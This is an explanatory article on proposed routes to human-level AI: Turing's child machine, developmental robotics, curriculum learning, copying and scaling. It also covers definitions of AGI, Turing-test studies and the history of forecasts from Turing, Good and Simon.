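# Pathways to human-level AI: teaching a machine like a child, copying it, and scaling up existing methods

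## What human-level AI means, and the three proposed routes to it

Human-level AI is a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do, and do it as well as they can. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly the same thing, although they differ on how capable the machine must be. The question of how to build such a machine is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think. Researchers have since proposed three main ways to build human-level AI.

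In the developmental route, the designer has to write only a simple learner, which is then meant to reach adult ability in stages through experience and teaching. Turing called such a learner a "child machine" and suggested giving it the best sense organs available, then teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them.

The copying route starts with a mind that already works, then duplicates it, runs it faster or has many copies work together. Suppose a company owns a program that can do the work of one competent software engineer. The program is a file, so the company can copy it onto a thousand computers and have a thousand such engineers the same day, with no further training. The most ambitious version is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

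The scaling route applies existing learning methods with more computing power, more data and larger models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the standard example. Their developers train them to predict the next word in a passage of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, George Musser reports the argument that this task is special because a program cannot do it well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

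### Networks, training and compute

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which chain together many units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next units. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A large language model has billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions.

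Training sets the parameters. The network starts with random values and produces an output, and the training program measures the error. For every parameter, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, then shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this cycle an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained network to get output. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so a chatbot that seems to learn something in a conversation is using the text of that conversation, and the next conversation starts from the same parameters.

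Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the network predicts a very large body of text or other data piece by piece. The data itself supplies the correct answer to each prediction. Reinforcement learning, which in language models usually comes afterwards, is training by trial and error in which rewarded actions become more likely. Turing had already described a machine that worked on this principle, and he saw its weakness, which is that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A program that writes a thousand-word proof and is told only that the proof is correct has one signal to learn from, whereas a thousand words of text in pretraining provide about a thousand.

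The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a machine and a different quantity.) As a rule of thumb, a standard language model needs about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it trains on, and about two per parameter for each token that it processes in use. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes

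6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

to train, while an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run costs as much computation as thirty billion such answers. A developer with enough hardware to train the model can therefore run a great many instances of it, and the copying route owes much of its appeal to that ratio.

### Creating a capable system and multiplying one

The developmental and scaling routes are both proposals for building the first capable system, whereas copying normally assumes one already exists. If a program cannot do a job, a thousand copies of it cannot do it either. Running a program ten times faster lets it finish a year's work in about five weeks, but does not improve its decisions.

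There are two exceptions. A human brain is already at human level, so a faithful emulation of one would itself be a first human-level machine, without anyone having designed a learner. The other exception is when many weaker instances add up to something stronger. Suppose one instance solves a hard problem in 10 percent of its attempts, the attempts fail independently, and someone can reliably recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of twenty instances succeeds is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The gain shrinks if any of these three assumptions fails. If all the instances have the same gap in their knowledge, the twentieth adds hardly anything to the first, and if a single instance has no chance of solving the problem, neither do twenty working separately.

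A developer can combine the routes by pretraining a network at large scale, teaching it further in stages, and then running thousands of copies. Even an emulation of a newborn's brain would still need to be taught. People who favour different routes therefore tend to disagree about which ingredient is missing from present systems. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. A supporter of scaling can accept this and reply that an inefficient learner may still end up able to do everything a person does. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what "human-level" means.

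### Defining it by behaviour, by work and by learning

Under the oldest kind of definition, a machine is at human level if people cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

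Experimenters have since run many versions of the test, usually with a machine and a person who both try to pass as human, and the design affects the result. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When it was prompted to convince the interrogator that it was human but given no character to play, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

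Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that short limits explain the earlier passes. Later results suggest that time limits are not the whole explanation. In a 15-minute version by Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 still won 59 percent of its games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test with no time limit in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training text. Their games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, and of 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. GPT-4-Turbo is older than both of these models, which may account for much of the difference.

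It is less clear what passing the test proves. Interrogators in the American experiments mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness did not know something, so a machine can fail the test by knowing too much. The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and only partly measures intelligence.

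Definitions based on economic work avoid that problem because they don't depend on how a system comes across. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI more narrowly and exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more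 than five times the cost of human labour.

The three wordings differ on whether physical work counts, how much the machine may cost, and which human it has to beat. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) criticize company definitions on the last point, because "human" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. They also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that has more to do with a contract than with the machine's abilities.

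A third kind of definition is based on learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates intelligence from skill. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. Skill alone proves little on this view, because a developer can produce it with enough data and practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this idea by placing a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and counting the actions it takes to solve each one the first time it encounters it. A system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over environments it has never seen.

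Critics doubt that the definition can rest on learning alone. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency varies widely along the learning curve, so the result depends on when one measures it. It adds that the definition rewards researchers for faster learning but not for better performance on tasks that matter. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that "learning" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the word covers a model picking up a task from examples in its prompt. A model with broad enough pretraining may also look like a quick learner only because its training data included something similar.

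An imagined program can meet some definitions of human-level AI and fail others. It does every kind of desk job better than nine in ten professionals, at a tenth of their wages, after training on millions of worked examples of each job. It easily meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it doesn't meet the survey definition because it cannot lay bricks. It fails the imitation game within a minute because, when somebody asks about its weekend, it replies that it is a computer program. It also fails on learning, since it needs five thousand hands of a newly invented card game to play as well as a person does after twenty. If the developer adds a page of instructions telling it to pose as a shy student, it might then start to win the imitation game without doing any job better or learning any faster. If the price of running it rises to six times a human wage, it no longer meets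 the Institute's definition, but it still meets the Charter's, which doesn't mention price.

But the learning test and the work test partly overlap. Most jobs change, and a program that learns slowly will fall behind unless its developer keeps retraining it.

Definitions of AGI also disagree about real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on learning did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were actually replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may already be out of date. Better models will not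 resolve the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI come in a few standard forms. The simplest is a probability by a date, such as a 10 percent chance by 2027. Another is a median year, by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50 percent, so that arrival is as likely after that year as before it. In a late 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, so the absence of such machines in 2028 would not refute the forecast.

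The wording of a question can move these dates by decades. Half the respondents were given a probability and named a year, while the other half were given a year and named a probability. The 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds almost the same as doing every *task*. The 50 percent date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues have no firm explanation for the gap.

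Many forecasts also carry a condition. Respondents to the question about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so 2047 leaves out whatever chance they gave to a war or a ban. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, has a condition that matters more. In April and May 2026 its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. To get a plain probability one multiplies the two figures. The chance of AGI by 2050 comes to about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the middle answers to two separate questions need not come from the same person.)

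Forecasters may also have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy or society. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

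## Turing's child machine and the first forecasts, 1948 to 1965

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this, but he did estimate how much work the program would take, and that estimate led him to the idea of teaching a machine like a child.

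### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of it held visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. (He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.) Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, and electronic parts ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he expected the main difficulty to be writing the program, not building the hardware.

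Turing himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, and the multiplication comes out if they work 333 days a year:

60 × 1,000 × 50 × 333 ≈ 10⁹ digits

With a more usual 250 working days a year, the sixty workers would finish three-quarters of the job, and completing it in the same time would take eighty people. The estimate also assumes that no page is thrown away and that somebody has to write everything in the store. Turing commented that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

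Turing's storage figure now looks low. A network with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, and the sixty workers would need 80,000 years to write it. This strengthens his case for having the machine learn most of its program. His forecast came true about twenty-five years late. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly less than 70 percent of the time, whether or not it was told to adopt a persona.

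### Writing the child instead of the adult

Turing wrote that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer simulating an adult has to write down the result of all three, while one simulating a child has to write only the initial state, which Turing hoped would be short. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If he was right, a modest program and the work of educating one child would replace three thousand person-years of programming.

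Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought it would go faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might cure it, whereas mutations in nature are random. But he also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine, especially late in its education, which would make causes hard to trace.

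Rewards and punishments carry little information, so Turing proposed using them to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, then doing much of the remaining teaching through those orders.

One version of the machine would have a system of logic built in. Its store would hold propositions, each with a label such as "established fact", "conjecture" or "statement by an authority". Some propositions would be commands, which the machine would carry out as soon as they counted as established. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. Its store already contains the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, so it infers that the command is established and starts the homework. Other commands would tell it which line of reasoning to try first, for instance never to use a method that it has proved slower than another. Turing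 thought these choices made the difference between a brilliant reasoner and a poor one, and that the machine could work some of them out from experience.

Turing also wanted a random element in the learning machine, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by guessing at random. Guessing requires no record of earlier tries, while counting may run into a long stretch with no solutions. Counting is faster in this example, however, because it reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. Turing's argument depends on his further assumption that learning, unlike this puzzle, has a very large number of satisfactory solutions.

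### The pleasure-and-pain machine

Turing had already tried to teach a machine of this kind, in a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery". According to Proudfoot's *Child machines*, Turing took the infant's cortex to be an "unorganised machine", largely random in construction, which training could turn into a universal machine, one that can run any program. To test whether rewards and punishments would be enough, he designed a "P-type machine", which starts with an incomplete program. When it reaches a situation the program doesn't cover, it makes a random choice and records the choice as a tentative line. A "pain" signal cancels the tentative lines, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent.

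No suitable computer was available, so Turing worked through the machine's steps with pencil and paper. He called the result disappointing. His method included running the machine with the pain signal applied continuously, and it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He thought he could probably organise it into a universal machine, but not easily unless he gave it a systematic external memory, and then it would no longer be so unorganised. He also conceded that his procedure was not much like teaching a child. The design was part of the trouble, because a pain signal cancels every tentative line, including any that were right.

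Half a century later Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, reported building the machine in software and in electronic hardware. In one experiment it controlled a simulated mouse that had to follow a smell to whichever of four feeding stations was active. The mice did not start as blank sheets, because Rouly gave them a sense of smell, drives such as hunger, and a ready-made library of behaviours to choose from. A control group of 255 mice could smell but not learn, and all died. Of 255 mice with the P-type learner, most also failed, several did marginally better, and three survived until Rouly stopped the run. Those three had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring. So the method can work, but rarely, and on a task far simpler than anything Turing had in mind.

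Other programmers took up the idea sooner. Proudfoot describes a program that Anthony Oettinger ran at Cambridge in 1951 to simulate a small child on a shopping trip. It remembered which shops stocked which goods, so it could go straight to the right shop on a later errand. Robot builders did not return to Turing's proposal in earnest until the 1990s.

### How much a child starts with

Turing's plan saves work only if the child's mind contains "little mechanism". His friend I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, instead called a baby "a very complicated 'device'" that evolution had taken billions of years to produce (Good, 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). Only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small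 lizard. A machine baby would then cost many times more to build, and a baby Newton only slightly more than an ordinary baby. Good still proposed to train the machine like a baby, at first by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talking.

Developmental psychologists have since found evidence for inborn structure. Babies a few months old look longer at a scene in which one solid object seems to pass through another, and Elizabeth Spelke and others infer that some knowledge of objects is innate. The inference is open to dispute, because babies that age have already had months to learn how objects behave.

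The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so a child can inherit roughly 6 × 10⁹ bits at most. A brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, too many for the genes to specify one by one, so experience or chance must settle most of the detail. To that extent Turing was right about the blank sheets. But 6 × 10⁹ bits is six times his estimate for the entire *adult* program. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, yet a fraction of it could still hold drives, reflexes and learning rules that would take his sixty workers decades to write, even if they knew what to write.

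If the child does start with rich structure, the developmental route can still work, but much of the work moves back into designing the child machine. Today's language models suggest that more training data can replace some of that design. They start from random parameters and a fairly short training program, which is close to Turing's notebook, and learn to hold a conversation from far more text than any child hears or reads. They support Turing's assumption that the program could be short, but not his assumption that a child-sized education would be enough.

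### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) went on to ask what would happen after such a machine grew up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

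Good was partly answering the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomic, but he thought that if anyone could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

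The first step of Good's argument is fairly secure. If people have built the best machine they can, and that machine is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, given similar resources. The later steps depend on how much each machine improves on the last. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving, the sequence levels off at about 21 percent above the first machine. An explosion requires that the gains hold up, and Good offered no measurement to show that they would. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and judged it "odds on" that there was none.

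Arthur Samuel of IBM doubted that machines could get ahead of their makers' understanding. He had written a checkers program that improved by remembering past positions and their outcomes and by adjusting how it evaluated a position, and it now beat him consistently. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel still held that instructing a machine in intelligence takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it is to simulate. He attributed his defeats to the program's memory, accuracy and speed. But as Turing had pointed out, a program that learns doesn't need a teacher who understands everything it comes to do, so Samuel's objection is weaker against learning programs than against programs that people write out in full.

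Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, because he doubted that a computer doing one thing at a time could match the brain's recall. Its instructors would teach it much as they would a child, partly through reward and punishment. A connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and one that lay idle for long enough would have a small chance of becoming one step weaker. He thought the machine would need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructors could teach it quickly and it could later teach them.

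Much of that description fits today's leading systems, apart from the short-range radio links that Good suggested for joining the artificial neurons. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early forecasts, shows how Good's dates changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In his 1965 paper he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was around 1994, plus or minus ten years. No such machine had been built when the century ended. AI systems now do part of the research used to develop their successors, so researchers can begin to measure the returns that Good had to guess at.

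### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a shorter deadline. He wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

The surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the job where its lead over the others is greatest or its lag smallest. Suppose a machine does accounts fifty times as fast as a person but digs foundations only twice as fast. A company with few machines will use them for the accounts and leave the digging to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds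 of unstructured problem solving. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) develops the same idea and argues that building specialised machines makes economic sense whatever the technical limits of AI.

Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all. This seems only partly justified. Comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do everything better, so the passage limits what Simon expected to happen to jobs without weakening his claim about what machines would be able to do.

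Simon reached that claim differently from Turing and Good. He and his colleague Allen Newell agreed that a person starts life with a program, which they attributed to the genes, but they studied how adults solve problems and wrote those methods directly into programs instead of proposing to raise a child machine. Burck describes the early successes of this approach. A 1956 program found proofs of theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them shorter than the original. A later program built on their methods predicted which shares an investment officer would choose and how many of each. Simon assumed that the same approach would extend to the rest of human thought. These successes were poor evidence for that, because both tasks had clear rules or a procedure that a researcher could extract by watching an expert.

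In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1964, when no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, he told Burck that he stood by the prediction. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon's forecast about work also failed, since machines still could not do every human job by 1980 or 1985. On Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, most AI researchers had lowered their expectations by the early to mid-1970s, as methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones.

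## Robots and programs taught in stages, 1990 to 2015

By 1990 programmers who followed Simon's approach had written software that could diagnose some diseases and play strong chess, but no robot could reliably find a cup on a cluttered table and pick it up. A few researchers decided to build machines that would start as babies do, with a body, crude senses and people to learn from. Their field, developmental robotics, was the first sustained attempt to build the child machine that Turing had proposed.

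### Cog

The best-known of these robots came from MIT. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) argued that people think largely in physical metaphors, so a machine would need a humanlike body to think in a humanlike way. Their timetable, which ran to September 1997, began with eye movements and locating sounds, moved on to grasping and recognising faces, and ended with "proto language" and imagination.

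Cog, the robot they built, resembled a person from the waist up and could move in 21 independent ways. Five years into the project, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues reported in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998) that it could shift its eyes to a target, turn towards a sound, point at things it saw, turn a crank and find a person's face and eyes. It could also copy a researcher's nod, according to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*. A baby does most of this in its first year. Cog never got as far as language or imagination. Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* (2005) gave Brooks's goals as a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's object recognition, so he had not yet achieved either.

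Cog showed how learning one skill can make the next one easier. It first learned which eye movement would bring a given point in the camera image to the centre. It could practise this alone, because after each movement the new image showed how far off it was. To learn pointing, it looked at a target, moved its arm and saw where the hand ended up. It then used the eye-movement skill to turn the distance between hand and target into a correction for the arm. A robot learning both skills at once could not tell whether a miss came from the eyes or the arm.

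### Starting with blurred vision and a stiff body

Newborn babies see poorly and cannot move each joint separately. Brooks and colleagues argued that these limits make learning easier, because a coarse problem has fewer possible answers to search.

A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million possible postures. If the robot can find out only by trial which posture reaches a toy, it might have to try them all. If it first locks four joints, it has only 100 postures to try. It can then keep the best of these and unlock the other joints one at a time, trying ten positions for each, for a total of 140 trials. Blurring has a similar effect on vision. Shrinking an image from 512 by 512 points to 32 by 32 cuts the number of values from 262,144 to 1,024, and a large object is still easy to locate.

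The shortcut works only if the best coarse solution is close to the best full solution. If the arm has to bend around a box to reach the toy, the right posture may need all six joints at once, and a robot that started with two may settle on a poor posture. A designer therefore has to know something about the task to choose helpful limits, which is a drawback if the goal is a robot that can learn any task.

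### Robots without a fixed task

Weng, McClelland and colleagues argued for that more general aim in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, published in *Science* in 2001. In ordinary robotics, they wrote, an engineer starts from a task, designs a way to represent it and writes a program around that representation. If the robot learns, it only adjusts numbers within the engineer's scheme. They proposed instead that the engineer build a body and a "developmental program" without knowing what the robot will have to do. People would then raise the robot, and the program would form its own representations.

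They based their hopes for such a general program partly on an experiment with young ferrets. When scientists rerouted the animals' optic nerves into the hearing pathway, the hearing part of the cortex developed an organisation normally found in the visual part, and the ferrets learned to do visual tasks with it. One set of learning rules may therefore serve several senses. The experiment doesn't show that the rules would be enough by themselves, since evolution has also given ferrets drives, reflexes and a body suited to them.

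Weng's robot, SAIL, learned to steer through corridors after a person had pushed it along similar ones. It also learned to recognise and reach for toys after people had guided its hand to them. Its trainers used "good" and "bad" buttons to encourage or discourage behaviour, much like the pleasure and pain signals of Turing's 1948 machine.

Later groups used a standard robot body, the iCub, a humanoid about three feet tall developed at the Italian Institute of Technology. It comes with no built-in skills, so each laboratory installs its own learning program. Scientific American's *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children* (2018) describes a study in which experimenters showed an iCub a ball or a cup and named it. The robot learned the names more easily if each object always appeared on the same side, because it could link the word to the posture needed to look there. Sixteen-month-old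 children showed a similar effect. In another study, robots that learned to count on their fingers represented numbers more accurately than robots that learned only the number words. These experiments are better evidence about how children learn than about how much robots can learn, because the vocabularies were tiny.

### Curiosity as a reward

A robot that learns only when somebody presses a button needs constant attention, so several researchers tried to reward robots for exploring. One obvious way is to reward surprise, meaning a large difference between what the robot predicted and what happened. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) pointed out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that such a robot might drive into a wall over and over, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce.

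They rewarded *learning progress* instead, which is the recent fall in prediction error:

learning progress = average error a short while ago − average error now

In their program, each average covered about 25 tries, and the two averages were 15 tries apart. Suppose a robot can choose among three activities, with the following errors.

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Learning progress |
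|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a rattle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching television static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rolling a ball | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A robot that seeks surprise will watch the static forever, because static never becomes predictable. A robot that seeks learning progress looks for activities where its prediction error is falling. It ignores the static and the rattle, which it has already mastered, and rolls the ball, which it is still learning to predict. Once its error with the ball stops falling, say at 0.05, the robot turns to another activity where its predictions have started to improve.

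Errors have to be compared within one kind of activity, because a robot that switches from the static to the rattle cuts its error from 0.50 to 0.02 without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the program sort its experiences into groups. It starts with one group and splits any group that grows too large, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each new group as similar as possible. Each group has its own predictor and error record. The robot usually picks the action whose group shows the most progress, but occasionally acts at random.

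They first tried this on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and had to predict how far away the toy would be. The toy's behaviour depended on the pitch of the sounds the robot made. At some pitches it jumped to the robot, at others it stood still, and at the rest it moved at random. After 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which made the distance easy to predict. It then moved on to the sounds that kept the toy still, when the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance to the still toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

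Oudeyer and colleagues then observed a longer sequence in a real robot. They put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In a typical run, it first looked around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and only later aimed each action at the right toy, an order nobody had programmed. In 200 runs of a simulation based on the real robot, the full sequence appeared 34 percent of the time. Every simulated run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78 percent included a period of successful bashing.

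The designers had still made the robot's world easy. They supplied biting and bashing as ready-made movements and put visual tags on the toys. Everything on the mat came to rest before the next action, so the robot never had to plan more than about a second ahead. The reward also can't distinguish a task the robot isn't ready for from one it can never learn, because neither shows progress. In the first experiment, errors on the wheel problem rose before they fell, and the robot returned to it only because some of its actions were random. With thousands of possible activities, random actions would seldom land on the one that had just become learnable.

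### Teaching simple sentences first

A curious learner sets the order of its own lessons. A teacher can also set the order, and researchers tested whether this helps on small language networks, which they could retrain many times with little computing.

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in an invented language that resembled English. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back in with each new word, which gives it some memory of the sentence. It needed that memory for sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer word "dogs".

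When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, the network failed to learn it. It sometimes matched a distant noun and verb correctly but got a neighbouring pair wrong. He then trained it in five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase contained only simple sentences, and the share with embedded clauses rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, to 100 percent in the last. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well.

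Children, however, hear complex speech from birth, while their memory improves as they grow. Elman therefore went back to the full language and limited the network's memory instead, erasing the feedback after every three or four words. He lengthened this span in each phase and removed the limit in the last. The network again succeeded, although it needed 12 passes through the data in the first phase instead of five. It could learn only from short stretches of text at first, so it learned the basic patterns before the long-distance ones. Elman suggested that children might need a limited memory to learn language at all.

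Other researchers could not confirm this. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found that similar networks learned such languages without starting on simple sentences. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, ran a larger set of simulations and could not reproduce the benefit of limited memory either. Starting small made learning worse when they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. These restrictions give a network more clues about which words in a long sentence belong together, so it gains more from seeing long sentences early. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its starting weights were too small. Elman had reported the same failure with several starting settings, so this may not be the whole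 explanation.

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more modest case for teaching in order. They trained a network to sort pictures of shapes into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It made fewer errors if it began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and did best when these easy shapes took up the first half of training. The advantage remained when the comparison network received the same pictures in mixed order. In a second experiment, a network learned to judge which word fits at the end of a short passage from Wikipedia. One version started with the 5,000 most common words and worked up to 20,000, while the other used all 20,000 throughout. The first version ended slightly ahead, with an average score of 2.78 against 2.83 (lower is better).

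Bengio and colleagues compared the easy examples to a smoothed map of a landscape. A learner that always walks downhill can get stuck in a small hollow, but the smoothed map has no small hollows, so the learner can find the right valley before the detail returns. If the smoothed map points to the wrong valley, the easy examples do harm. The same limit applies to the trick with the locked joints, and it would explain why staging helped in some experiments and hurt in others. None of these results supports the stronger claim that a general learner needs an education in stages.

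### Tutors and virtual preschools

A teacher does more than choose the order of lessons. In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) listed nine methods a tutor could use on a machine. The tutor can give extra rewards for good moves, split a task into parts, offer easier versions of it, or pick out the situations the learner handles badly. It can also take over the learner's controls, demonstrate, call out instructions, explain, or share the work. They argued that a well-tutored machine could reach human level with less built-in potential than one left to learn alone.

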